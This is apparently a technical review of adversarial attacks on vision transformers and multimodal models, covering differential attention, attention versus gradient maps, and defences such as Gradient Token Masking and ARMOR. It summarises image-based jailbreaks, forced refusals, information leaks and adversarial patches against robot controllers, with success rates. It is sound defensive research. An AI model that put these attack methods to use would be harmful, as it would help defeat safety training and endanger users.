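| Patch | Score in map 1 | Score in map 2 | Net attention | Gradient, maps respond alike | Gradient, maps respond oppositely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
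| B | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.15 | −0.25 |

If a change to patch A raises its score in both maps, the subtraction cancels most of the effect, and the patches rank in the same order by gradient as by net score. If the change raises A's score in the first map and lowers it in the second, the subtraction adds the two effects. Patch A then has the larger gradient, although its net attention is almost zero. Increasing its input by 0.1 would raise its net attention from 0.01 to 0.05.

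### When the two gradients add up

Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, analyse this effect for whole attention maps. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the gradients of the two maps with respect to the perturbation, and let $\rho$ be the size of the second gradient divided by that of the first. Then

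$$\lVert\nabla (A_1 - \lambda A_2)\rVert = \lVert\nabla A_1\rVert\,\sqrt{1+\lambda^2\rho^2-2\lambda\rho\cos\theta} .$$

If $\lambda = 0.8$ and the gradients are equally large, the square root is 0.2 when they point the same way, 1.28 when they are at right angles and 1.8 when they are opposite. Takahashi and colleagues focus on angles with $\cos\theta < 0$, which they call negative gradient alignment, because the last term then increases the total. But the net map is more sensitive than the first map alone whenever $\cos\theta < \lambda\rho/2$ (0.4 in this example), which includes unrelated gradients, where $\cos\theta$ is close to 0.

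The formula doesn't establish that differential attention is more sensitive than standard attention, because training also affects how sensitive the first map is compared with an ordinary model's map. Even with opposite gradients, the first map would need to be at least 0.56 times as sensitive as the ordinary one for differential attention to be more sensitive overall.

Takahashi and colleagues argue that training encourages opposite gradients, because subtraction sharpens focus on a region only if the first map is high there and the second is low. This is plausible for relevant regions. But irrelevant content cancels only if both maps respond to it in the same way, so the angle between the gradients may vary across an image.

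Their measurements support the general claim. Negative alignment was common in small vision transformers with differential attention. It also appeared in DiffCLIP, a version of CLIP with the same mechanism, where it was strongest in the first layer. They also estimated how much attention maps changed under random perturbations of up to 8/255, relative to the size of the perturbation. The maps changed more with differential attention in every comparison, though the paper gives the amounts only in charts. Random perturbations can miss the worst case, and a large change in an attention map doesn't necessarily mean a large change in loss.

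The attacks are a more direct test. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, attacks changed the prediction on these shares of images:

| Allowed change | Differential attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255, whole image | 23.6% | 18.7% |
| 1/255, whole image | 28.2% | 23.1% |
| 2/255, whole image | 38.7% | 38.6% |
| 4/255, whole image | 63.2% | 64.9% |
| Adversarial patch, 4 by 4 pixels | 45.6% | 40.7% |
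| Adversarial patch, 8 by 8 pixels | 64.7% | 61.4% |

Differential attention was about 5 points more vulnerable at the two smallest perturbation budgets, where a difference in gradients should matter most, but the gap was gone by 2/255. It was also 3 to 5 points more vulnerable to adversarial patches, which the gradient analysis can't explain because it applies only to small changes.

Takahashi and colleagues found a larger effect when they varied the starting value of $\lambda$ in a one-layer model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. With a budget of 1/255, the attack success rate rose from 41% at $\lambda = 0.5$ to 85% at 0.8, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed at 86 to 87%. At 0.85 the success rate fell to 75%. Under the formula, it would have kept rising if the gradients were opposite and nothing else changed, so training must have altered the maps in some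 other way. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that too much subtraction reduces the vulnerability.

Robustness also depended on depth. In models with 1 to 12 layers, attacks at 1/255 succeeded most often against differential attention with a single layer. They succeeded less often as layers were added, until differential attention was more robust than standard attention. At 4/255, attacks on both kinds of model succeeded at high rates. Takahashi and colleagues attribute the improvement to noise cancellation that accumulates over the layers. For models with $D$ layers, their bounds are $L_{\mathrm{base}}^D$ for standard attention and $(\bar\alpha L_{\mathrm{DA}})^D$ for differential attention, where $L_{\mathrm{base}}$ and $L_{\mathrm{DA}}$ are the sensitivities of each layer and $\bar\alpha$ is a cancellation factor below 1. From these bounds they derive the depth at which differential attention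 becomes more robust than standard attention.

This derivation doesn't work. Raising two positive numbers to the same power preserves their order, so if the averages don't change with depth, whichever bound is lower for one layer is lower for any number of layers. The crossover was therefore found by experiment but has no satisfactory explanation. The individual attention maps didn't become more stable either, since their average sensitivity per layer rose with depth.

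The results for pretrained models were mixed. DiffCLIP was consistently more vulnerable than CLIP on COCO photographs, but the differences on ImageNet were small.

Takahashi and colleagues did not compare regions within an image, so they don't show how often sensitive patches have low net attention in practice. A study could measure this by comparing the loss change in each region with both the net map and the sum $A_1 + \lambda A_2$, which stays high where two strong scores cancel.

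### Attention maps after adversarial training

Adversarial training perturbs the images at each step to raise the loss, then trains the model on the perturbed images. When Takahashi and colleagues trained their one-layer model this way with a perturbation budget of 1/255, the attack success rate at that budget fell from 85% to 43%, but accuracy on unaltered images also fell, from 87% to 74%.

In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) compared the attention maps of ordinary and adversarially trained versions of DeiT-S and XCiT-S. XCiT-S is a transformer that also uses convolutions and mostly calculates attention between feature channels instead of patches. The adversarial training used a perturbation budget of 4/255. For each model, they plotted the class token's attention in every head of the last layer.

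They describe the adversarially trained models' maps as significantly more interpretable, meaning that attention concentrates on the object and different heads highlight different parts of it. The ordinary DeiT-S had mostly sparse maps that looked alike across heads. They also mapped the size of each patch's key in XCiT-S. The ordinary model's map had bright patches at random positions, much like the outliers that Darcet and colleagues later studied, and these disappeared after adversarial training.

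Croce and Hein judged all of this by eye from a few example images. A map that seems to match the object more closely may be easier for people to understand, but that doesn't show that it predicts sensitivity better.

The same paper has half of the evidence needed to test this. Croce and Hein attacked each of the 196 patches of several images separately, with no limit on the change, and mapped the resulting loss. In the adversarially trained models, the loss was highest where the attack covered features typical of the object's class. The ordinary models had no such pattern, which agrees with Gu and colleagues' finding that DeiT is almost equally weak everywhere. Adversarial training therefore seems to move both attention and vulnerability toward the object, so we expect the two to correlate better, but Croce and Hein did not calculate the correlation. They also scaled the brightness of the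 loss maps separately for each model, so brightness doesn't show how large the differences in loss were.

Even a clear correlation might arise only because attention and sensitivity are both higher on the object. Suppose that whether a patch lies on the object accounts for half the variance in attention and half the variance in loss change. The two would have a Pearson coefficient of 0.5 even if attention contained no information about which parts of the object were most sensitive. An outline of the object would predict sensitivity better than the attention map.

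Croce and Hein also ran a stronger attack that chose positions by trial. It attacked every position for 20 steps, including positions that straddled four patches, then continued with the 20% of positions that had the highest loss. This reduced the accuracy of a normally trained DeiT-S to 0%, whereas Fu and colleagues' attack on the patch with the most attention had left 6.25%. The comparison isn't equal, because the new attack ran in full on dozens of positions per image. But Croce and Hein also reduced the accuracy of a normally trained DeiT-B to 0% with a single patch fixed in the top left corner, where Lovisotto and colleagues had left 13.1%. Position hardly matters if a strong enough attack works even in a corner. An adversarially trained DeiT-S kept an accuracy of 21.4% under the attack that searched for positions, which leaves more room for some positions to be safer than others.

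### Robust models that attend to blank backgrounds

In some layers, a robust model can attend less to the object than an ordinary model does. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines FARE and TeCoA, two versions of CLIP fine-tuned on adversarial images. In the first layer of ordinary CLIP, the class token's attention followed the edges and textures of objects, whereas in the first layer of FARE it was concentrated on bright or blank areas, often in the background.

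The first attention step also became almost independent of the image. Nie and colleagues found that its outputs for pairs of unrelated photographs had an average cosine similarity of 0.37 in ordinary CLIP, 0.98 in TeCoA and 0.985 in FARE. If this step adds nearly the same content for every image, its attention map can't contain much information about which regions of a particular image are sensitive.

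Attention could even be higher in less sensitive regions. Nie and colleagues estimated how much each first-layer head in FARE contributed to robustness, and the most helpful heads were those that attended most strongly to white areas. They suggest that white areas are stable because pixels near the maximum value absorb small perturbations. This explains at most part of the stability, because an attacker can't brighten a white pixel but can still darken it by the full perturbation budget. If half the gradients in a region point towards darkening, the region keeps about half its first-order sensitivity.

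Nie and colleagues then built a model in which first-layer attention has no effect. They added a filter that slightly blurs the input to ordinary CLIP, and replaced the output of the first attention step with a fixed response taken from FARE. Over 16 datasets, the model classified 64.5% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 69.8% for ordinary CLIP. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, it scored 55.6%, while ordinary CLIP scored zero. The filter probably accounts for much of this robustness. Pixels can influence the rest of the network only through the residual connection around the first attention step, so a first-layer attention map has no causal connection to the loss.

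Other robust models may keep attention closer to where it was. In *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024) observed that adversarial perturbations change which parts of an image CLIP associates with a text. They trained the model to keep this text-guided attention on perturbed images close to the original model's attention on unaltered ones. In Nie and colleagues' tests, the resulting model scored 50.2% under AutoAttack, between TeCoA's 48.2% and FARE's 52.8%. Training that limits changes in one kind of attention can therefore produce comparable robustness, although the first layer may still have changed. A stable attention map would remain usable for longer during an attack, but it could still highlight the wrong regions.

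### The missing comparison

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared attention with loss gradients, patch by patch, in an adversarially trained vision transformer or a multimodal model with a robust encoder. Of the two closest studies, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) tests how stable attention maps and gradient maps are under perturbation, but not whether they highlight the same patches. *PatchGuard* found that attention was more spread out in an adversarially trained model than in an ordinary one, but it related this spread to the vulnerability of whole images.

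The models for such a comparison exist. Croce and Hein used public versions of DeiT-S with and without adversarial training. For multimodal models, FARE and TeCoA are good to compare with ordinary CLIP because they started from its weights. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, also built versions of LLaVA around larger robust encoders. They found that adversarially training a LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder made it perform worse on both unaltered and attacked images, so the comparison would need to start with a robust encoder.

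For each pair of models, researchers could divide the same images into equal regions and record each region's attention in the first, middle and last layers. They would then sum the absolute loss gradients in each region and attack each region separately at budgets such as 1/255, 4/255 and 16/255. Spearman's coefficient, calculated within each image, would show how well attention ranked the regions by gradient and by the change in loss each attack caused. Repeating the calculation without attention sinks would show whether sinks hide a relationship, and repeating it with only the regions on the object would show whether the object's outline creates one.

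Small perturbation budgets may barely change a robust model's loss, leaving the regions' sensitivity ranking mostly to chance. Repeating each attack from several random starts would show how reliable the ranking is, and therefore how high a correlation any map could reach.

If Croce and Hein's visual impression is right, the correlation between attention scores and adversarial sensitivity should be higher in the last layer after adversarial training. Nie and colleagues' results suggest that it should be weaker, or even negative, in the first layer, and both could be true of the same model.

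## Finding the image tokens through which an attack works

A defender has to find the parts of a possibly altered image through which an attack works, whereas an attacker using an attention map starts with a clean image and predicts where a change would do the most damage. In the defender's image, the perturbation may already have changed both the attention scores and the gradients. In the robot-control attack in *DRIFT*, the altered area received little attention before the adversarial patch was added, so an attention map of the clean image would have missed it.

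Gradients can change in the opposite way. After a fully successful attack, the model assigns the attacker's intended output a probability close to 1. This saturates the softmax over possible outputs, so the loss gradient can be small at every token, including those through which the attack works.

*Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, May 2026) describes Gradient Token Masking (GTM), a defence for multimodal models that uses gradients to find the image tokens through which an attack works. GTM scores every image token as it enters the language model, replaces the highest-scoring 5% with zeros (about 29 tokens in LLaVA-1.5) and lets the model answer from the rest. It doesn't first check whether anyone has altered the image, so it also blanks tokens in clean images.

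### Blanking one window at a time

Zhang, Ma and colleagues first tested whether an attack depends on the whole image. They took an image that made Qwen2-VL produce a fixed text, replaced a window of neighbouring image tokens with zeros, and recorded the attack success rate as they moved the window along the sequence. The attack still worked at most positions, but its success rate fell sharply in a few narrow ranges. They report the same pattern for an adversarial patch and for an image made to bypass the model's safety training, though only in charts.

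The test shows that some tokens are necessary for the attack. Zhang, Ma and colleagues also conclude that a small set of tokens can sustain the attack alone, but the test can't show this because it always leaves most of the image in place. A critical token also may not mark where the attacker changed the pixels most, because the vision transformer has already mixed information between patches.

### When the first word looks normal

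An obvious way to find the critical tokens is to take the gradient of the attack's loss at each image token and rank the tokens by the size of this gradient. This is slow because it requires backpropagating through the attacker's whole target text, which the defender also doesn't know in advance. A faster method uses only the probability of the first token in the response.

The method that needs less computation fails if the attack leaves the first token of the answer unchanged. Suppose the model would begin its answer to the clean image with "I", and the attacker's text also begins with "I". The attack affects only the later words, so the probability of "I" is weak evidence about the attack. Zhang, Ma and colleagues call this match "token alignment".

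Let $\pi_\tau$ be the probability of the first token $\tau$, $z_\tau$ its score before the softmax, and $e_j$ the vector of image token $j$. Then

$$\nabla_{e_j} \log \pi_\tau = \nabla_{e_j} z_\tau - \sum_{\tau'} \pi_{\tau'} \nabla_{e_j} z_{\tau'} .$$

When $\pi_\tau$ is close to 1, the two terms nearly cancel. If the model has only two possible first tokens, the gradient is $1-\pi_\tau$ times a difference that doesn't depend on $\pi_\tau$ directly, so it is fifty times smaller at a probability of 0.99 than at 0.5. The factor $1-\pi_\tau$ is the same for every image token, so it doesn't change their ranking. The ranking is unhelpful because it shows which image tokens could change the first word, and the attack can succeed without changing that word.

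Zhang, Ma and colleagues prove that under token alignment, the gradient on the attacked image equals the gradient on the clean image plus a term of order $\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change in the image tokens. They infer that ordinary content dominates the ranking. But their proof implies that the clean gradient is close to zero, so the extra term isn't necessarily small by comparison.

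Their own score avoids the output probabilities. Let $h$ be the vector that the last layer produces at the position that predicts the first token, and let $J_j$ be the matrix of its derivatives with respect to $e_j$. The hidden-state gradient norm is

$$s_j = \big\lVert \nabla_{e_j} \lVert h \rVert \big\rVert = \frac{\lVert J_j^\top h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert} ,$$

or how fast the length of $h$ can change as image token $j$ changes. High confidence in the first word doesn't flatten this gradient, because the calculation stops before the output softmax. The vector $h$ may also contain information about how the response will continue. The score takes one forward and one backward pass and doesn't require the attacker's text.

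### Does the score rank tokens like the full gradient?

Zhang, Ma and colleagues claim that it does, up to small errors. With $L$ as the loss over the attacker's whole text, their theorem is

$$\lVert \nabla_{e_j} L \rVert = C\, s_j + O(\varepsilon),$$

where $C$ is the same for every image token. Only tokens with nearly equal scores could then change places.

The proof assumes that the model is almost certain of its first token on the clean image, that the attacker's text starts with the same token, and that the attack succeeds with a small, smooth change to the image tokens. It also assumes that the rest of the response depends on the image mainly through $h$. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$, the chain rule then gives $\nabla_{e_j} L \approx J_j^\top g$. Finally, the proof assumes that $g$ points in nearly the same direction as $h$, so $g \approx \lambda h$ for some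 $\lambda > 0$. Substituting this gives $\lVert \nabla_{e_j} L \rVert \approx \lambda \lVert h \rVert s_j$, which is the theorem with $C = \lambda \lVert h \rVert$.

The result depends heavily on that last assumption. Suppose $h = (1, 0)$, changing token A moves $h$ at the rate $(1, 0)$, and changing token B moves it at the rate $(0.2, 1)$. The scores are then 1 for A and 0.2 for B. But if $g = (0, 1)$, the loss gradient is 0 at A and 1 at B, so the order is reversed.

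There is reason to doubt that $g$ and $h$ line up in practice. The models in the study normalise the last layer's vector before turning it into probabilities, and the definition doesn't specify whether $h$ is the vector before or after this step. If it is the vector before, changing its length without changing its direction has no effect on the output, so the part of the gradient that passes through the output is at right angles to $h$.

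It is also doubtful that later words depend on the image mainly through $h$. In a standard transformer, later tokens attend directly to the image tokens and to the first position's states in earlier layers, but not to that position's last-layer output. The theorem is therefore better treated as motivation for the score than as a guarantee. The experiments don't compare the two rankings directly, so the main evidence is how well the defence works.

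### Attack success and the cost on clean images

Zhang, Ma and colleagues tested GTM on Qwen2-VL-7B, Phi-3-Vision and LLaVA-1.5-7B. The attacks aimed to make a model produce unwanted text, leak information, refuse ordinary questions or, in what are called jailbreaks, comply with harmful requests. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

| Attack | No defence | GTM |
|---|---|---|
| Image made for one prompt, Qwen2-VL | 90.5 | 0.0 |
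| Image made for one prompt, Phi-3-Vision | 99.1 | 1.6 |
| Image made for one prompt, LLaVA-1.5 | 99.6 | 1.3 |
| Image made for many prompts, fixed text, four budgets | 100 | 0–5.5 |
| Jailbreak through the image, four budgets | 68–97 | 0–0.9 |
| Jailbreak through image and text, three methods | 31–99 | 10–25 |

The defence almost eliminated most attacks that used only the image. It was less effective when the attacker also controlled the text, presumably because blanking image tokens leaves adversarial text intact.

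Token alignment, where the attacker's first token matches the model's normal one, also weakened the hidden-state score. When the tokens differed, masking by either the hidden-state score or the first-token probability left an attack success rate of 0.9%. When they matched, the rates were 24.5% and 30.9%, respectively. These percentages fit a test of 110 cases, which would make the gap only about one standard error. A larger test on Qwen2-VL used two jailbreaks that control how the response begins. The hidden-state score left success rates of 7.9% and 20.2%, against 13.1% and 31.5% for the first-token method. These figures imply 520 prompts, which would make the gaps about 2.8 and 4.2 standard errors. The hidden-state score therefore works better than the first-token method under token alignment, but some attacks still succeed.

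Masking 5% of the tokens with GTM lowered Qwen2-VL's scores on clean images by about 9% in relative terms on two benchmarks, according to the appendix of Zhang, Ma and colleagues, although they describe the loss of performance as virtually nil. The model's score on MM-Vet fell from 62.3 to 56.8, and its accuracy on HR-Bench-4K, a test of recognising tiny objects, fell from 67.6% to 61.8%. Fan and colleagues had blocked half of the image tokens in early layers of other models with almost no loss. The models and the way of blanking tokens differ, but the contrast suggests that on clean images GTM picks tokens needed for the answer.

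Jailbreaks optimised against the GTM defence succeeded on up to 19.1% of prompts at a budget of 32/256 and up to 31.8% at 64/256, compared with less than 1% for ordinary jailbreaks. They worked even with the highest-scoring tokens blanked. The dependence on a few tokens therefore comes partly from how attackers usually optimise their images, and not from a fixed weakness at certain positions.

### The missing attention and random controls

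The only other score the study tests against GTM is the first-token gradient. It doesn't compare GTM with masking the tokens that receive the most attention, or with masking random ones. The moving window comes closest to a random control, since most windows left the attack working, but it blanks neighbouring tokens together, while GTM can pick tokens from anywhere in the image.

A random control matters because a defence with nearly the opposite rule also works. *AMIA* (2025) blacks out the few image patches least similar to the prompt's text, and reports that this greatly reduces the effect of adversarial images on a model's safety. Attacks may rely on patches unrelated to the prompt, or they may be fragile enough that many kinds of masking disrupt them. AMIA also changes the pixels before they reach the vision encoder, so one black patch can alter many tokens.

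Even a large drop in attack success wouldn't fully validate the gradient ranking, because a token with a large gradient can still have little effect when removed. Masking the same share of tokens in the same attacked images, chosen by attention, by gradient and at random, would show how much each ranking contributes.

### Detecting adversarial patches by their attention

Defences that use attention mostly look for adversarial patches, which can attract the model's attention. *Understanding and Defending Patched-based Adversarial Attacks for Vision Transformer* (2023) describes ARMOR, which uses unusual attention patterns to find and mask the altered area, and reports that it detected more than 95% of adversarial patches. This figure can't be compared with GTM's results because it counts patches detected in image classifiers, while GTM's results count attacks that still succeed against multimodal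 models, often with changes spread over the whole image.

A newer test shows where attention is useful. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) tested ARMOR on two robot controllers, OpenVLA and π0, with 280 clean and 280 attacked camera images for each of four groups of tasks. It measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random attacked image gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. The table gives averages over the four groups. Without an attack, OpenVLA completed 68% of its tasks and π0 completed 92%.

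| Controller | Change to the image | Tasks completed | ARMOR's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Seven kinds of adversarial patch | 0–5% | 0.83–0.96 |
| OpenVLA | Added picture of a robot arm | 4% | 0.51 |
| π0 | VLA-Hijack patch | 21% | 0.92 |
| π0 | EDPA patch | 82% | 0.51 |
| π0 | UPA-RFAS patch | 76% | 0.44 |
| π0 | Added picture of a robot arm | 45% | 0.48 |

ARMOR detected the patches that did the most damage and missed the two that did little. A method based on image entropy did detect those two, scoring 0.97 and 0.99. ARMOR may have missed them because a patch stands out in the attention pattern only when it strongly affects the model. The extra robot arm is an exception. It made OpenVLA fail almost every task, but ARMOR detected it no better than chance, perhaps because attention to a realistic arm looks normal. AUROC measures only how well a method flags attacked images, not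 whether it locates the attack within the image.

Attention may be less useful for locating a perturbation spread over the whole image. Fu and colleagues found that very small perturbations of this kind barely changed a vision transformer's attention maps. But *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* describes attention collapsing onto a single patch after an attack, so the effect on attention depends on the attack and the model. Even when attention collapses, that patch may not be where the attacker made the most important change.

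### What gradients highlight in an attacked image

Wang, Li and Xu's own defence uses gradients. It estimates the robot's position in the image twice, once from the robot's joint sensors and once from the model's visual features, and takes the gradient of the mismatch with respect to each pixel. The gradient map highlights both the adversarial patch and the real robot, since changing either affects the mismatch. The defence therefore excludes the robot's area, as estimated from the sensors, then masks the highest-ranked tokens until the mismatch is small enough. Under the seven patch attacks, this raised OpenVLA's success rate from at most 10% to between 42% and 75%, depending on the attack and the group of tasks.

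GTM has no such independent information about which parts of an image are legitimate. It can give a high score to a token that carries the attack or to one that carries the answer, which would explain why it hurts performance on clean images.

Gradient-based maps can also miss the altered area. *IAP* (2025), a study of adversarial patches designed to be invisible, used Grad-CAM to map attacked images. The map's brightest point lay outside the altered area in more than 70% of cases on every network except ResNet-50, where it was 53.7%. These figures don't show that the map was worse than chance, since a randomly placed point would also usually miss a small area. But a defender who masked only the brightest point would usually have left the patch in place.

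In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the altered patches rarely had the largest gradient either. GTM's success is consistent with this because it masks 5% of the tokens rather than one, and it can stop an attack by blanking a token that the attacker's output depends on, even if the most heavily altered pixels are elsewhere.
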